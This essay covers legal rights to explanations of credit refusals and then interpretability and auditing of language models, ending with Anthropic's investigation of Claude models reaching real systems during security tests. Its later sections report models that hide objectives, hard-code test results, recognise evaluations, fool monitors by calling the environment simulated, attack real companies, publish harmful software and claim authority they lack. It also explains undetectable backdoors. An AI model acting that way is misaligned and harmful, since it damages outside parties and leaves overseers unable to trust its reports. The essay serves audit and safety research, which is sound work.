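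Defenders of after-the-fact explanations add that no readable model can do what image and language models do. They also ask less of explanations than Rudin assumes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. That standard is sensible for an engineer looking for faults but low for a letter refusing someone a mortgage. For credit scoring, Rudin seems to me to have the better argument, and a bank that uses a black box should at least have to show how much accuracy it gains. Even with a readable model such as a scorecard, someone still has to decide whose points to compare the borrower's with.

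### The right to an explanation in Europe

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency explained that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna wanted a credit agency to show a woman it had scored its formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check her own. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gave her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy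 that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This arrangement suits the evidence, because a customer can use a short explanation but can't test whether it is true, as an authority with the formula can.

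This right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It may still apply when a lender buys the score from someone else. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in the earlier SCHUFA case that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act extends to decisions that a person makes using the output of a high-risk system, including many in lending and hiring. The person affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Its original start date was 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this is still the Act's general start date, with delays only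 for particular duties and systems. The main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring now start in December 2027, so a refused borrower may struggle to rely on Article 86 before then.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders must send a refused applicant an adverse-action notice that gives specific reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary.

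For scoring systems, the commentary allows lenders to compare an applicant with all applicants or with those at or just above the pass mark, or to use any other method that gives similar results. The borrower above could therefore lawfully receive a notice that lists either debt or income first.

In 2022 the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In May 2025 it withdrew this guidance and a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring (Federal Register, 2025). The underlying regulation still requires accurate reasons.

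Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. This may help many borrowers more than a better explanation method would. A borrower who sees that the model counted a debt she paid off last year can point out the mistake without knowing the debt's Shapley value.

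These methods only partly meet the legal requirements. Shapley values can produce the ranked list that an American notice needs, but the law lets the lender choose the comparison. A counterfactual can give a European customer something concrete to act on, but does not explain the whole procedure. LIME is harder to defend under either system, because both require the actual basis of the decision and LIME only approximates it. An explanation can still be useful in a dispute over one loan, because it gives the borrower a factor to correct or challenge and gives a regulator a definite statement to test against the model.

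### From one refusal to the whole system

Explaining a single decision does not show whether a model is fair across all applicants. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants are equally likely to repay, but the model approves 70 people in one and 50 in the other because their rental histories differ. The bank sends out 80 refusals, and each truthfully gives rental history as the main reason. Even someone who read all 80 letters could not see the gap without knowing who belongs to which group and how many people the bank approved.

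Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B, which requires the notices, has no longer recognised disparate impact, meaning discrimination shown by a rule's effects rather than its intent, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued to overturn the change. KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged. A borrower's lawyer would need the bank's decisions on all applicants to bring a case under these laws.

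## Reading a language model's internals to find hidden behaviour

An auditor can read the model's activations to test the bank's claim that its mortgage assistant has no hidden favourites. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers that the next layer uses as input. In Llama 3.3 70B, a widely used open model, each list has 8,192 numbers and there are 80 layers, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens produces about 1.3 billion numbers, with no labels to show what they represent.

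### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe looks for one thing that the auditor has already thought of. It takes an activation h and computes

score = w · h + b

by multiplying each number in h by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. To find the weights, the auditor needs labelled examples, such as 500 conversations in which the assistant had an instruction to push the most profitable loans and 500 in which it did not. Software picks the weights that best separate the two groups. A high score on a new conversation then suggests that the assistant is pushing loans there too. But the probe may have learned to recognise the wording of the instruction. It would then give a low score to an assistant that had picked up the same bias from the bank's old mortgage files. And even a probe that separates the groups perfectly shows only that the information is in the activation.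 The model might not use it to choose a loan.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which it learns from a great many activations:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first line turns h into a much longer list, f, and sets any negative values to zero. Each position in f is called a feature. The second line approximately reconstructs the activation from the features. The loss is the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the active features, weighted by λ. Training lowers the loss, so it favours accurate reconstructions from few features. The auditor gets a short list of active features for each token.

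Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in this loss rewards features that people can understand. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. A feature that responds to any number above 60 might be labelled "retirement" because those passages all concern pensioners. The label would predict the feature's activity well on similar text but fail elsewhere. A concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training data may have no feature, so an auditor can't conclude from a missing feature that the language model lacks the concept.

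### The logit lens and steering

A language model converts its last layer's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activation to produce a ranked list of tokens. If "lifetime" ranks high while the assistant is still greeting a 66-year-old customer, the auditor may want to ask the assistant about lifetime mortgages. However, the middle layers may store information in a different form from the last layer, so the list can be noise. A word may also rank high merely because the customer has just used it. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, first adjusts for what the later layers usually do to an activation.

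Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The auditor runs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question, and averages the difference between their activations to get a steering vector, v. Adding it during a new conversation gives

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The output is an altered answer, which the auditor compares with the ordinary one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. An auditor who took such a confession at face value could accuse the bank of something its assistant never does.

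Interventions are more reliable for testing an explanation the auditor already has. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, the swap would probably have failed. But the experiment took a great deal of work for one prompt.

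### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor feeds in activations with a question such as "What is the assistant trying to sell?", and the oracle answers in plain English. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained one on about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage. They tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method.

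An oracle's fluent answers are often false or vague, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026). An oracle can also reconstruct the conversation from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns nothing beyond what the transcript would have shown. Asking the same question repeatedly helps to identify the more reliable answers. On a secret-word task, the oracle's answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but less than a fifth of the cases remained. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle states is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right.

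Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under audit together:

1. The verbalizer takes one activation and writes a few short snippets of text about it.
2. The reconstructor sees only the text and computes an activation from it.
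3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

The published versions for Claude models recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among activations, whereas always guessing the average activation would recover none. Step 3 does not require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting far from that style.

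NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more often right about broad themes than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They still prefer NLAs to oracles for open-ended work, because an oracle's answer can be a guess based on the question. When they asked one oracle about a query on bypassing electronic locks, its explanation of the model's answer was a remark about memorable brand names.

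Šekrst and Geld object to the training target itself, which rewards a description for letting the reconstructor find the right activation, whether or not the description is true. Similarly, the nickname "the Colonel" can pick out the right customer even if he never served in the army. Editing a description and observing the effect partly answers this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of an unfinished couplet, computed the difference between the two rebuilt activations, and steered the model with it. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. This shows that the description is connected to what the model does next, but not that every sentence in it is accurate.

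*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLAs can explain a mistake. The researchers gave a small model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got that one wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. NLA descriptions could help a judge distinguish errors caused by the mark from other errors to some extent, but neither longer training nor a better design made them more helpful. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. An auditor faces the same kind of question when asking whether the mortgage assistant would have recommended a cheaper loan to a younger customer, and can answer it more reliably by changing the customer's age and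 asking again.

Longer training even made the descriptions worse on some of the tests while the reconstructions kept improving, so a developer can't use the reconstruction score as proof that its NLA audits well. NLAs also take a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and the auditor has to choose which ones to examine. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing across 4.7 million descriptions. A simple ranking based on the structure of the chat usually found more relevant descriptions than signals from the model's own computation did.

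### Four teams and a model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that tested such methods. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, according to which all reward models share 52 odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

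The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all succeeded. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that got the model to respond outside its usual role. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. People often cite this as evidence for white-box access, but the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the result can't show which mattered more.

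Later work suggests that this success depended largely on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that AI agents could solve the same puzzle with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one whose data left out the fictional study. The successful autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating documents. In their own experiment, agents equipped with an NLA identified the objective with no training data to search, while sparse autoencoders did not help. An agent would notice the chocolate, read descriptions of the activations across the recipe, and find references to known biases of reward models.

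That is a real advance, but it concerns one model, and the researchers trained the NLA on the layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the objective behind them. An auditor of the bank's assistant would have no earlier work showing which layer to use.

Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the fictional study, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the final stages of training, and those that could search all the data looked mainly there.

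### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

Results from one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B that played a fictional assistant. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others have a narrow trigger. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but responds normally to everyone else.

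The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training one version of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Both versions readily gave confessions when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method trained a model to imitate answers with the confession edited out, and the stronger one also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

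The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned the target model, used its tools, and after writing 25,000 tokens gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each target with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
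| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box: text completion, prefilling and a helper model. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. It can also write the next message as the user, which may reveal what kind of user its training led it to expect. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer and the target must continue from there. The helper is another model that generates many varied prompts and returns all the results.

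White-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model. On models that learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with a white-box tool. On models that learned from demonstrations and received the same milder training, it stayed at about 34 per cent. With the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on models that learned from documents and by 3.8 on those that learned from demonstrations. Of these tools, activation oracles and a form of steering derived from confessions did best. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little on any kind of model.

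The black-box result is also less general than it appears in the table. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of attempts on the two kinds of model that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58 per cent and the four kinds are equally numerous, so its rate on models that had learned from demonstrations was only about 31 per cent, a modest improvement on chat. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

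The scoring was generous because it allowed the agent ten guesses. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Why evidence does not always lead to an answer

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the attempts where text completion without a helper was available, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill the target's replies, it often supplied words the target would probably have said anyway.

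Evidence can also distract the agent. When it read summaries of Petri's transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to test theories that came from Petri. With access to Petri, it identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified the model that cares unusually strongly about animals in 37, down from 60. Honesty steering led the agent to pursue false confessions.

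In other cases the agent had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed an active feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding puzzles and never tested for cheating. A human auditor would face the same difficulty if a feature labelled "later life" were active in the mortgage assistant, because the feature could indicate age discrimination or an ordinary conversation about pensions.

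Evidence from the model's internals was sometimes enough for the agent to find the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, the agent detected one version of the model that opposes AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With the autoencoder, it asked about AI policy after seeing features about government and regulation. But it succeeded in 15 attempts each with prefilling and text completion with a helper.

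### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. The analogy holds only if the tools perform about as well on natural faults as on planted ones. There is evidence that tests on planted faults can either overestimate or underestimate how well the tools work on natural ones.

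Minder and colleagues found, in work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces in its activations that are unusually easy to read. A bias that builds up gradually over ordinary training may leave fainter traces, so benchmarks that use narrowly trained models could make white-box tools look better than they are.

But planting a behaviour can damage the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. One had learned to answer only yes or no, so it gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with a gentler method, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. In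 a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the correlation between general knowledge and the lens's success was 0.76. Earlier tests may therefore have underrated the lens because they used damaged models.

Their own experiment is closer to the bank's problem. They gave medical models one of three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 versions. The agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Greater realism had no consistent effect. The Jacobian lens revealed more about racially biased models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, and less about gender-biased models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain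 them.

Researchers disagree on the remedy. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing ordinary conversations into the training to hide the traces. Wang and colleagues advise against this unless there is another reason to do it, because it changed the style of the models' written reasoning. They also cite a study by Szablewski and colleagues, which found that the results of interpretability tests depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the model. AuditBench's 58 per cent, and its 22 per cent average for the hardest kind of model, therefore can't be treated as the detection rate for a natural bias.

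### Interpretability before a release

Developers' own audits provide some evidence about behaviour that nobody planted deliberately. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model switched, as if the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. The result is strong because the training data independently confirmed the explanation.

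Most findings in recent audits concern whether a model recognises that it is being tested or graded, and so might behave better than usual. In ten of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, NLA descriptions showed such recognition in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those ten, there was no mention of it in the model's written output. Making the tests more realistic tended to lower the NLA measure, as one would expect. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing the prompts' artificial style would respond in the same way, so the experiment does not establish that the model believes anything.

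In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA also flagged fewer transcripts than could be identified from what the model wrote. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from answers of several thousand, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right beside a written remark about testing did not mention testing.

Developers now use such readings routinely. Bazzani and Mossing note that NLAs helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its activations indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed every transcript in an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for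 awareness of being tested. In 43 per cent of transcripts the score was 6 or more, which means that the readings linked this awareness to a choice the model made. The share was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique on the forum LessWrong in which cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because if awareness makes the model more careful, the audit understates the risk in ordinary use, and a reader can't tell whether the difference is trivial or serious.

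It is easier to show that interpretability has changed what developers report than what they release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). During 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything an interpretability tool had found in advance.

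### Backdoors that full access would not reveal

Better tools may close some of these gaps, but only up to a theoretical limit. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved two results about a dishonest trainer.

The first result applies to auditors with black-box access and to models of any type. If secure digital signatures exist, the trainer can add a backdoor so that no auditor with a realistic amount of computing power can find an input on which the altered model differs from the honest one. The second result applies even if the auditor has the weights and the training data, but only to certain simple models that rely on random numbers. The trainer tampers with those numbers and otherwise follows the normal procedure. If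 certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, the auditor can't distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

The white-box result therefore does not cover a language model trained in the usual way, and neither result concerns a bias that a bank's assistant learns by accident. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to larger networks, including language models, in 2024. Their version requires a stronger cryptographic assumption and a developer who scrambles the finished network to make it unreadable. The scrambling should make an auditor suspicious.

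Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2024 that a defender can remove some backdoors without detecting them. Their methods depend on the correct answers having a simple mathematical structure, which mortgage advice lacks. For now, the proofs mainly rule out a guarantee that an auditor with full access could certify any model as free of planted behaviour.

### Should outside auditors see the weights?

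Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for giving auditors access to a model's internals in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with the weights can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, read the activations, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Another argument for access is that it lets auditors work independently of the developer. A developer that knows which tools the auditors use could train its model until those tools no longer detect a problem, which might remove the signs of a behaviour but not the behaviour itself. It is harder to prepare for tools that outsiders build themselves, but to build an NLA they need enough access to train copies of the model.

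The usual objection to giving auditors a model's weights is security, because each additional copy could be stolen and the weights are a developer's most valuable asset. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or send instructions to its servers without receiving the weights. This reduces the risk of theft, but the auditor has to trust that the servers are running the right model.

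AuditBench supports a different objection, that white-box access may not be worth the trouble when the best tools are black-box. But its black-box tools involve writing the first words of the assistant's answer or making it continue raw text, which an ordinary customer of the bank can't do. An auditor would still need the developer's permission, though granting it would expose far less than handing over the weights. The results also come from an agent based on a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of white-box readings.

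Training data may deserve as much attention as the weights. In the hidden-objective puzzle, agents that searched the right part of the data found the fictional study almost immediately. A bias that arises naturally is unlikely to have a document describing it, but the Russian answers came from faulty examples that somebody could find. The bank's auditor could sensibly ask first for prefilling, text completion and the old mortgage files, and then for activations if the behaviour remained unexplained. The higher audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose require white-box access in any case.

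### What it means to find nothing

If a tool's output suggests that the assistant steers customers near retirement towards expensive loans, an auditor can test this without trusting the tool. She can write 200 enquiries, send each one twice with only the age changed, and compare the recommendations. A clear difference confirms the suspicion even if the tool is unreliable. The test takes an afternoon, so she loses little time if she finds no difference.

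A search that finds nothing cannot be followed up in this way. Suppose the chance of a hidden bias is 10 per cent before the audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58 per cent of biases, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. If it detects 22 per cent, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the results were independent, because the same agent tends to miss the same behaviours each time.

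Nobody knows the true detection rate for natural behaviour, so this calculation is only an illustration. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will clear a model if none of the descriptions are incriminating. Developers face the same temptation. In its August risk report, Anthropic gave its alignment assessment as one of several reasons to think that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was unlikely. It also listed as a limitation of the report that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

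## An investigation that used transcripts and interpretability together

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret hidden in a simulated network and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

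### Searching the transcripts

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them a week later. The company had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

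To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone unnoticed for seven months, partly because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

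The first search therefore failed because of how its runs were chosen. The incidents had happened because people were wrong about which tests had an internet connection, so a search limited to runs that seemed to have one could easily repeat the mistake.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

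Finding four known cases is a modest test of a search. A search that missed a fifth of all serious incidents would have a 41 per cent chance of finding all four (0.8⁴), and one that missed half would have a 6 per cent chance. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find. The result also does not rule out less serious cases, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

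An AI reviewer can also read the right transcript and reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on three of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly called the environment a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect with an internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and flagged nothing when given the actions and results alone. Anyone who uses AI to search a large record should probably search it both with and without the reasoning.

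### Reading what the models wrote

Anthropic investigated mainly by reading each model's actions and the reasoning it wrote before them. In July the company had taken much of that reasoning at face value. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic concluded that the models had believed this, "arguably reasonably". On that reading, the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the models' own tendencies).

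A closer reading made this less convincing. Mythos 5 wrote that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and one action later that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Five times, it responded to signs that a system was real by noting that its next step would work either way, though never while considering a harmful action. It also never systematically tested whether the systems were real.

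The researchers then checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether the output pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies called 79 per cent of the outputs real. During the incident, the model had clearly called only three of them real, about 1 per cent. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

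That gap probably overstates the bias. The copies were asked a direct question, but the original model was not. The original's instructions also said there was no internet access. Security exercises often include realistic details, as the July report pointed out, so the model had reason not to treat such details as proof that the setting was real. Still, the internal research model had similar instructions and called 31 per cent of its evidence real, compared with 66 per cent for its separate copies. The two models' figures are not strictly comparable, because the 31 per cent covers only a period in which the model was debating the question.

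The main limitation of this method is that models do not write down everything that affects their actions. If a model's written reasoning contains no doubts, an auditor can't infer that there were none.

### Asking a model about its own run

An investigator who has a complete transcript can question the model partway through a run, even if the run ended months ago. The researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, add a question from a person, and let the model answer as if someone had interrupted it there.

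The investigators asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. The share had fallen to about 15 per cent by action 250 of about 1,880, and was near zero when the model published the software, even though evidence that the systems were real had been accumulating throughout.

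The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see. When it conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7 per cent. Anthropic correctly reasons that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed, but a model that makes up a new answer each time could contradict itself without concealing anything.

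Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the answers, which is a serious problem for this method. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, said in 75 per cent of answers that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. When a question spelled out how unevenly the internal research model had treated the evidence, that model at least partly admitted to bias in every answer. Both questions were leading. The admissions may be accurate, but AuditBench showed that models can confess falsely, so an admission needs other evidence to support it.

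### Re-running a model from an edited transcript

Reading transcripts and questioning a model can show how it explains an action, but not what caused the action. To test causes, the researchers changed something in a transcript shortly before a harmful action and ran the model many times from that point. Another model judged whether the harmful action still occurred. The table gives the results for one decision point in each of three incidents.

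| Model | Change to the transcript | Re-runs in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| | Signs that the systems were real | about 45% |
| | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
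| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | A fictional company's name in place of the real one | 100% |
| | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the target was real | 0% |

Signs of a real system raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 noted that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. If a mistaken belief in the simulation had been the main reason for its behaviour, weakening that belief should have made more difference. An unambiguous statement that the target was real did keep the model from publishing the software as planned, although in 22 per cent of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

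Opus 4.7, by contrast, already recognised that the company was real. Further evidence of this did not change its behaviour, but information about permission did. The two models had therefore attacked real systems for different reasons, and a developer would need to train them differently to correct each one.

The re-runs also weakened the most encouraging finding of the July report. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and Anthropic had noted that only the most recent of the three models did this. When the researchers re-ran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions in about 43 per cent of runs. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and the model might have continued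 indefinitely.

By September Anthropic had withdrawn its original interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The 31 August post had already named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded the evidence. The September assessment kept both problems, renaming the first "biased reasoning", and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

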